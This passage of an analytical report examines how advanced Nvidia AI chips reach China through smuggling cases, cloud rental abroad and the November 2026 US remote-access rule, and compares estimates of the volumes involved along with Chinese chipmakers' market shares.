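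In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of those servers reached China in April and May 2025. For the rest, they argue more broadly that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers, and that "most" of what it ordered for the defendants went to China. Read literally, "most" means at least $1.25 billion, but prosecutors have not published a list of deliveries that adds up to that amount.

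In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but according to the indictment, the inspectors had seen dummies. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers that the buyer was supposedly storing. Prosecutors say Sun helped set up dummies for that visit too and made false statements to the officer.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. So one participant has admitted the conspiracy, but no court has tested the $2.5 billion figure. Prosecutors have not charged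 Nvidia or Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three men.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's replies

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, may be a case of comparable size. It is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of purchases, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records. Those imports included at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, so about 50,000 are unaccounted for.

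The gap is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the chips went to China. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia became concerned when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, so some of the missing chips may have been in storage. C4ADS also traced a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese, Megaspeed's purchases have needed a US licence since November 2023, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

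The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to the two departments' joint statement of 17 November, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later, while a committee of Nvidia's independent directors was still investigating. On 1 December he met House investigators and said in a prepared statement, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), that Nvidia had complied with the law, had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. Representative Gregory Meeks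 said that by the end of the interview Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Two days later, Huang said publicly in the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

His admission doesn't help much in estimating the number of chips. The House committee's Republican majority said he could not recall, or did not know, how many Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

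Nvidia's main defence is that it follows the rules but cannot control its chips once they move down the supply chain, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). It also points out that it voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, although the government had neither blacklisted the company nor sent Nvidia a formal letter requiring a licence. But Nvidia had some warning, because Commerce investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier, and Huang testified that he learned of the government's inquiry in 2024.

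The company has also argued that smuggling is impractical because diverted systems get no service or support from it. But people who pay up to double for servers in China are evidently willing to go without that help.

### Singapore and the smaller cases

Singapore charged three people with fraud in February 2025 over servers that news reports linked to Nvidia chips. Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million. Epoch AI's list of cases has two entries, Li Ming ($140 million) and Aperia ($250 million), that add up to the same sum, so they are very probably the two parts of this case. Together they account for about 15,600 H100s.

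Several smaller prosecutions follow the same pattern. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Texas company, Hao Global, that bought chips from an American supplier and exported them under false descriptions. It also describes a California reseller, Earthmade Computer, that allegedly sent servers through Kuala Lumpur. In Florida, prosecutors say a supposed estate agency called Janford Realtor bought chips for China. The table gives the status of each case in December 2026.

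| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, United States | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, $510 million expressly said to have reached China | Admitted by one defendant, denied by another; the third is at large |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips not found at its sites | Alleged; under US criminal investigation, and the company denies wrongdoing |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of transactions | Alleged; three people charged in February 2025 |
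| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers | Alleged; charges announced in October 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Admitted in a plea deal |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | Alleged |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers said to have entered China | Alleged; nine people indicted in August 2026 |

The dollar figures measure different things, so they can't be added. Hao Global's $160 million includes chips that never left the United States, and Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea deal indicates reached China. At the $25,000 per chip implied by the Singapore entries, those H100s would be worth about $44 million, just over a quarter of the $160 million. In the Taiwanese case, too, only 57 percent of the servers allegedly reached China.

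C4ADS searched shipping and purchasing records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in all. That averages about $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one server with eight accelerators.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it considers its total almost certainly too low. The Supermicro case supports this, since the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in two months of 2025 is 38 times the value of all 50 shipments in the C4ADS count. Sellers show up in trade records when they describe their goods accurately, and large smuggling operations have a strong incentive to misdescribe theirs.

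C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists some of the contracts, including one in which a state research institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. These purchases are weaker evidence of smuggling than the shipments, because some of the chips may have entered China before they were restricted. Nvidia could legally sell A100s there until October 2022 and A800s for another year. But the contracts do show that institutions with government and military ties can buy restricted hardware through ordinary tenders.

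### From known cases to a total

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China. It first counted chips that left the legal supply chain, then estimated how many chips dealers sold in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two figures should roughly match.

For the first method, Epoch AI compiled a list of cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

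| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Singapore fraud case (two entries) | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases and dealers | about 13,000 | about 13,000 |

The entries are rounded, so they don't add up exactly to the totals. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the H100e. Both entries are the highest plausible figures, since the Supermicro entry assumes that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China and the Megaspeed entry assumes that every missing chip did.

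Epoch AI corrects for this before it does anything else. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and somewhere between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80 percent accuracy. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. In simplified form:

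total = known cases × accuracy ÷ detection rate

The full model draws random values for each uncertain number thousands of times and records the spread of the results, but the method is easier to follow with single values. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the two big cases, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed about 55,000. The other cases bring the sum to roughly 191,000, and multiplying by 0.8 leaves 153,000. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000 H100e.

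The next table changes only the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 percent | 610,000 |
| 33 percent | 460,000 |
| 60 percent | 255,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full calculation from diversion cases gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the simple sum produces almost the same range. The result therefore depends much more on the detection rate, which nobody has measured, than on the analysis of individual cases.

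Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of about 25 percent for chip smuggling, partly by analogy with its estimates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Its 90 percent range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. It expects detection to be higher than for some other illegal trades because an investigator who catches a regular smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments. That reasoning is sensible, but tax evaders and chip smugglers face different investigators and leave different evidence.

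A detection rate of 25 percent would mean that about 460,000 H100e went undetected. Smuggling that many would take more than five further schemes as large as the Supermicro one after the discounts, or about 3,600 the size of the Florida case. Schemes on Supermicro's scale involve many suppliers, banks and freight companies, so five of them could hardly all stay hidden for long. This is a reason to suspect that the detection rate, measured by volume, is above 25 percent and the total somewhat lower.

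On the other hand, new cases keep appearing. The Earthmade charges and the Taiwanese indictment both came after Epoch AI published its list. If Earthmade's $300 million of servers held the same mix of chips as Supermicro's, they would add about 17,000 H100e, or 6 percent, to the list's original total. Investigations also take a long time to become public. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company well before the indictment revealed the case.

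The estimate depends heavily on two unfinished cases, and reading them more strictly would lower it about as much as assuming a high detection rate. If we count only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that the indictment expressly traces to China, and none of the Megaspeed chips, the known cases total roughly 59,000 H100e. With the same accuracy discount and a detection rate of 25 percent, the estimate would be about 190,000 H100e. This reading is probably too strict, because the indictment says that most of the servers went to China.

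### The resale market

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. One dealer told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

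From these reports, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. It generally assumes that a dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom, the geometric mean, about 1,560, is the sensible midpoint. The same method gives about 75 dealers in 2024, who together would have sold about 117,000 chips.

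Some buyers smuggle chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI scales the figure up. It assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade (range 57 to 96 percent). Dividing 117,000 by 0.82 gives about 143,000 chips for the year. The full model's estimate is higher than this simple calculation gives, because a few very large dealers can raise the total much more than small ones can lower it.

The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China over the next three months. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for individual dealers selling at a much higher rate during those months.

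The resale method yields about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This estimate rests on weaker evidence than an indictment. Dealers have reason to exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and several may advertise the same servers. A chip resold between dealers can also be counted twice. These errors would all make the estimate too high. The model includes an allowance for private deals that no journalist sees, but the size of that allowance is a guess.

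### The blended figure

Epoch AI combined the two methods by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging them, with more weight on the diversion cases. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The weighted average of the two methods has a median of 660,000, closer to the higher method's median of 700,000 than to the lower one's 530,000, even though the lower one has more weight. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. For example, if one draw is 400,000 from the diversion method and 2 million from the resale method, their unweighted average is 1.2 million, far above either median. Draws like this are common enough to raise the median of the blend, while very low draws cannot lower it by nearly as much.

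Averaging also narrows the range. The bottom of the blended range is higher than that of either method alone, because a low draw from one method seldom coincides with a low draw from the other. This would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors, but they share some evidence, including several dealers who appear in both lists and possibly some of the same Supermicro servers, which Epoch AI acknowledges. If the press exaggerated those deals, both estimates will be too high. The true range is probably wider than the published one, especially at the bottom.

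Epoch AI also writes that it is "almost certain" the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. That is slightly too confident, because its blended range begins at 290,000 and the diversion method alone allows for a total of 180,000. A safer claim is that the total is very likely in the hundreds of thousands.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS made the first of the three main estimates, in June 2025. It modelled the two kinds of false buyer separately, using press reports for inputs such as the number of cloud companies acting as fronts and the size of their orders. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It estimated that chips smuggled that year provided a median of 10 percent of the computing capacity China added for training AI models, with a range from 1 to 40 percent.

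CNAS also had rougher evidence to compare this with. The online listings it found implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although it warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable. One Chinese start-up founder had guessed that China held more than 100,000.

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward through 2025 and estimated that smugglers had brought in 452,000 H100e by the end of that year, with a 90 percent range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table uses Epoch AI's summary of all three estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

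| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total to end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | takes the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates are not independent, so their closeness is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure. Epoch AI's resale method follows CNAS's assumptions about how many dealers there were in 2024 and how many chips each one sold, and Epoch AI consulted analysts from both earlier projects. All three also rely on largely the same articles from a handful of newspapers. If the reporters happened to meet dealers who were unusually large or who exaggerated their sales, every estimate would be too high. Epoch AI's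 only substantial new evidence comes from the diversion cases, and any estimate based on them depends mostly on the share of diversion that is detected, which no one has measured.

The remaining difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates comes more from the type of chip than the number. Epoch AI counts about 23 percent more chips over the two years but 47 percent more H100e, because it assumes roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, each of which counts as much more than one H100. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the Supermicro indictment includes B200s and the *Financial Times* found them widely available in China.

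The newer chips also explain most of the growth in smuggled computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents.

How useful the chips were for frontier AI depends on how they were distributed among buyers as well as on the total. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3 percent of the world's stock and comparable to what the US company xAI had at the end of 2025. But xAI could use many of its chips on a single model. Buyers who ordered 200 or 300 chips from a dealer could train small models or run existing ones, but their chips would be of little use to a laboratory in another city. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases matter more because suppliers on that scale could provide a few large customers with tens of thousands of chips each. The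 published evidence seldom identifies those customers.

None of the estimates covers 2026. The arrests have disrupted at least one major supplier, and the November licensing requirement should make the usual South-East Asian purchases harder. Washington has also allowed some H200 sales, which would reduce demand for smuggled chips if Beijing let Chinese companies buy H200s. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether smuggling will rise or fall. Its count omits both the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a front company and the chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

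## Can Chinese firms use restricted chips without importing them?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 can rent one in another country. A cloud company with no Chinese parent buys the chips and installs them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The customer uploads its program and data, runs the job remotely and downloads the result. If the job was to train a model, the result is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights take up about a terabyte at one byte each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry that to Shanghai in under 15 minutes.

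Renting chips in this way was generally legal until November 2026, because BIS had long held that the export rules did not cover computing capacity. The law firm Wiley adds in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS took a similar position on software, so a company could let foreigners run programs on its American servers as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

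The licence requirement depended on who owned the chips. From November 2023 a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to bring H100s into Malaysia, but a Malaysian-owned company could import the same chips without one and rent them all to the Chinese company. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, described such rentals as neither secret nor illegal under the law at the time. The US government may now see some of them differently. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments.

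Huawei could not get around its blacklisting by using chips without importing them, because a phone needs its processor inside it and a foreign foundry had to ship the chips it made.

### How much Chinese companies rent

The largest known arrangement is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where the American company Oracle runs a cluster for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. ByteDance has also worked with Nvidia through a smaller provider, Aolani Cloud, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that ChinaTalk cites.

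Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 to use 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, that is 37,500 H100 equivalents. Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, but this count doesn't show how many got access.

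In some arrangements, the data centre's owner, the operator of the servers and the final user are three different companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. A supplier that checks only the address on the order may never learn who the final user is.

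In the most detailed estimate of the total, ChinaTalk puts the computing power that Chinese companies can reach remotely at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Remote access is the largest of the four sources it estimates, ahead of Chinese-made chips at about 904,000. But the ranges for those two overlap, so Chinese-made chips could easily be the larger source.

The analyst, Aqib Zakaria, started with clusters that Chinese companies are known to use and gave each a range of possible sizes. The Johor cluster affects the result most. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in South-East Asia and a narrower one for INF Tech, a Chinese company whose chip numbers are confirmed. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, he relied on tender documents and press reports. He then multiplied the sum by a factor to account for undiscovered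 arrangements. The estimate is the median of many random draws from these ranges.

The multiplier is the weakest part because it stands in for what the evidence leaves out. ChinaTalk considers smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, the least understood part of the market. It has heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking them for capacity but doesn't know how many of these companies agreed. The four main American cloud providers all declined to tell it what share of their computing serves Chinese companies.

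The published range for remote access is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access the "mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of its range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling, which it considers easier to estimate. The size of the known deals doesn't establish the total either. Reaching a million H100e would take about 27 deals as large as Tencent's, which is plausible only if the Johor cluster is very large or many contracts remain secret.

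A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much computing China would need to train and run its models. He arrived at about 2.8 million H100e from all sources, almost the same total as Zakaria's. ChinaTalk presents this as a cross-check but concedes that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The comparison also checks only the total, which would fit a smaller rented share and more smuggling equally well.

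King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, similarly calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud companies' capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60 percent. ChinaTalk's median estimates imply an increase of about 56 percent over the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies own.

The two figures agree less than they seem to, because King's depends on a share that nobody outside the cloud companies knows, and ChinaTalk's includes Asian and European providers. But King's reasoning shows why a small share matters so much. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates the world's stock at about 20 million H100e. If Chinese companies rented a twentieth of that, they would have over 50% more computing power than they own.

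### Training at a distance

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over a network. If that were right, a million H100 equivalents abroad would matter much less to frontier AI, since they would mainly run finished models.

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article disputes this, and the reader has the better argument. Thousands of chips exchange results many times a second during training, so delays between them slow the training, but those chips are all in the same building. The engineers in China only have to start the job, watch it and collect the weights. Johor is about 2,600 kilometres from Hong Kong. A signal in optical fibre makes the round trip in roughly 26 milliseconds, or somewhat more on a real cable route, which an engineer would hardly notice.

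Moving the training data is not a serious obstacle either. Fifteen trillion tokens, the word fragments that models learn from, take up about 60 terabytes as text. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could send that in about 13 hours, which is short compared with the weeks a training run lasts.

Latency would matter if a company tried to link chips in Malaysia and China, or in many scattered data centres, as a single cluster. Nobody could therefore use all 1,026,000 H100e for a single model in the usual way, but a company with one large cluster doesn't need to link sites. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which is stronger evidence that Chinese firms can train models abroad than any argument about latency.

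The reader thought Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a bigger barrier. These rules could keep a company from training a model in Johor on its Chinese customers' conversations. They would also complicate answering those customers from there, since every question would have to leave the country. The rules are much less of a problem for text from the public web. Rented clusters abroad are therefore probably best suited to serving users outside China and to the initial training of large models, which is the use US officials most wanted to prevent.

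### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS did not write the rule and attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that happen with a BIS rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

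The rule restricts the chips according to what the data centre will do with them, rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case.

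"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Tencent's deal in Japan involves nearly 50 times that amount.

Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid. An operator cannot stay below it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among small sites if the sites are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work as a single system. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster explains that the chips remain covered after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, however small the American share of the server's value.

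A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, since the threshold applies to each data centre, not each customer. It could use these scattered chips to answer users' questions, but latency between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on them.

The second main part of the rule addresses diversion by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

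That exemption does not cover remote access. Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia for its own or local use without the new country licence, but it needs a licence if it will use them to serve ByteDance above the threshold. The requirement appears not to apply to data centres inside the United States, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that an American company installs in Virginia goes through none of these. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would bring remote access under export law.

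The third part tightens the foundry rule of January 2025, under which a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. A designer that BIS has not approved now has fewer ways to overcome that presumption if it or its ultimate parent is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Those countries now include Singapore and Malaysia, so Huawei would find it harder to repeat the Sophgo scheme with a shell company in either one. BIS says it wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

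The starting dates have caused some confusion, because the much-reported 90 days apply to only one group of data centres.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licence for new shipments to data centres that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Tighter foundry presumption | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the grace period for qualifying goods already on their way | 30 days after the rule took effect |
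| Deadline for public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold to get a licence | 17 February 2027 |

If an existing data centre misses the February deadline and keeps serving its Chinese customers, it will "face future export restrictions". This threat is stronger against an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips than against one that has all the chips it needs and a long contract. Much of the new capacity in South-East Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

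The rule has two other weak points. One is its exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app displays. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same security threat, but the accelerators that run them can also train a language model. ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations, could plausibly claim the exemption for many chips, and the operator would have to monitor how the chips are used.

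The other weakness is the "knowledge" requirement, which leaves room for front companies, as the 2020 foundry rule did. BIS requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but Megaspeed's complicated ownership suggests how hard that can be.

### Leverage over rented chips

One can reasonably prefer that Chinese companies rent chips rather than smuggle them. The owner of a rented chip can record how much each customer uses, limit that use and end the service, but nobody can recall a smuggled server. A Chinese developer that depends on foreign clouds also depends indirectly on the US government continuing to allow the rentals. The rent goes to American, Malaysian or Japanese companies rather than to Huawei.

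But if an operator cuts off a Chinese company, the company keeps the models it has already trained and may use them to build new ones. Renting also gives Chinese companies access to better hardware than they can lawfully import. ChinaTalk notes that the South-East Asian clusters contain leading-edge chips and concludes that remote access makes the controls on those chips "impotent".

Metering gives the US government leverage only if someone reports the usage to it, and no one had to before November 2026. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies be required to identify their foreign customers, but the government never put the proposal into effect. Washington could have learned who was renting chips and cut them off, but it did neither. The rented chips were therefore as much a leak in the effort to hold back China's frontier AI as any other, and they were probably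 more useful to Chinese firms than smuggled chips spread among hundreds of buyers.

Early reactions suggest that the new rule is having some effect. Malaysia, which had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told operators within days to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has good reason to cooperate, since BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are reassessing projects in Johor that depend on Chinese demand. By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money they had set aside for Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

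That last response limits the leverage, because the threat of a cut-off works best while Chinese companies still expect to keep renting, and each use of the threat gives them another reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. BIS may not intend a complete cut-off. It applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants to own chips in Malaysia, but it has promised case-by-case review when the same company wants to rent them from a Malaysian owner. It could therefore license most of the existing capacity, or almost none.

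## Can Chinese-made chips replace the ones withheld?

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can move their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips only as fast as Chinese chipmakers can produce them. Those chipmakers already have a large share of the Chinese market, probably well over half in 2026. But Huawei makes only about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, and less than 4 percent as much total computing capacity. The main constraint is memory, followed by the density of the transistors that Chinese factories can print.

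### Shares of the Chinese market

The most widely quoted figures for 2025 come from the research firm IDC, which counts about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China that year. Reuters reviewed the IDC data, and Khaleej Times ran the story as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The table gives IDC's figures, with rounded shares.

| Supplier | Cards shipped | Share |
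|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit | 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and other Chinese makers | about 340,000 | 9% |

Chinese brands together had a 41 percent share. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia's share was about 95 percent before the export controls shut it out, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

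IDC sorts the cards by brand, so it counts an Ascend as Chinese even if it contains TSMC dies and Korean memory, as many did in 2025.

Card counts also leave out differences in speed. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and most of the rest 910Bs. On 16-bit arithmetic, a 910C is rated at 0.76 of an H100 and a 910B at half that, so the total comes to about 550,000 H100e. Nvidia's 2.2 million cards would come to only 330,000 H100e if they were all H20s. Nvidia's actual mix of cards is unclear, but Huawei may already have sold more rated computing power in China than Nvidia legally did, with little more than a third as many cards.

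*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports projections by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce for China's AI server market in 2026. TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56 percent of the market, chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves 23 percent, and foreign suppliers 21 percent. It puts the foreign share in 2025 at 34 percent, whereas IDC's figures give 59 percent. The two firms must be measuring different things, perhaps different classes of server. In TrendForce's series, the Chinese share rises from 66 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026. It would appear to nearly double if TrendForce's 2026 figure were compared with IDC's 41 percent for 2025.

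DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* gives a third, narrower count. It forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of IDC's total for Chinese brands.

Forecasts in dollars are even harder to compare, because shortages can raise prices, and so the market's value, without any increase in the number of chips. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to be worth about $67 billion in 2030, with domestic companies supplying 86 percent of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and blamed a tight supply of components, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

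### Huawei's claim to have passed Nvidia

The claim that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China comes from Huawei. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, made it to reporters at the company's annual conference on 17 September 2026 (transcript in ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达*, 2026). Xu limited the claim to data that can be counted, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). Huawei concedes in its press release that Nvidia's Chinese share is hard to establish and that it relied on data it collected itself, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cites The Register.

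The claim is plausible because Washington had stopped most of Nvidia's sales, and by the time it allowed the H200, Beijing was steering buyers to Chinese chips. Nvidia said that small H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of its second-quarter data-centre revenue. But countable data leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, most of which are Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's median estimates for those two sources total about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, compared with 904,000 for Chinese-made chips.

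Market share can also rise without any growth in Chinese production. If Nvidia and AMD had sold nothing in China in 2025 and Chinese makers had sold the same 1.65 million cards, the Chinese share would have been 100 percent instead of 41, but buyers would have had 59 percent fewer cards. Something similar is happening now, although Chinese output is also growing. Xu told reporters that Huawei's sales depend on how much it can supply, not on its sales effort, and ServerNews reports that he admitted Huawei cannot meet demand even within China.

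### From 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e

*Huawei's roadmap to 2031* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, close to the figures from IDC and from Patel and colleagues, and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship that many. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips that year.

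Huawei's main Ascend chip of 2026 is the 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is for processing prompts (a stage called prefill) and has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT is for training and generating answers, and its bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, slightly more than that of Nvidia's H100.

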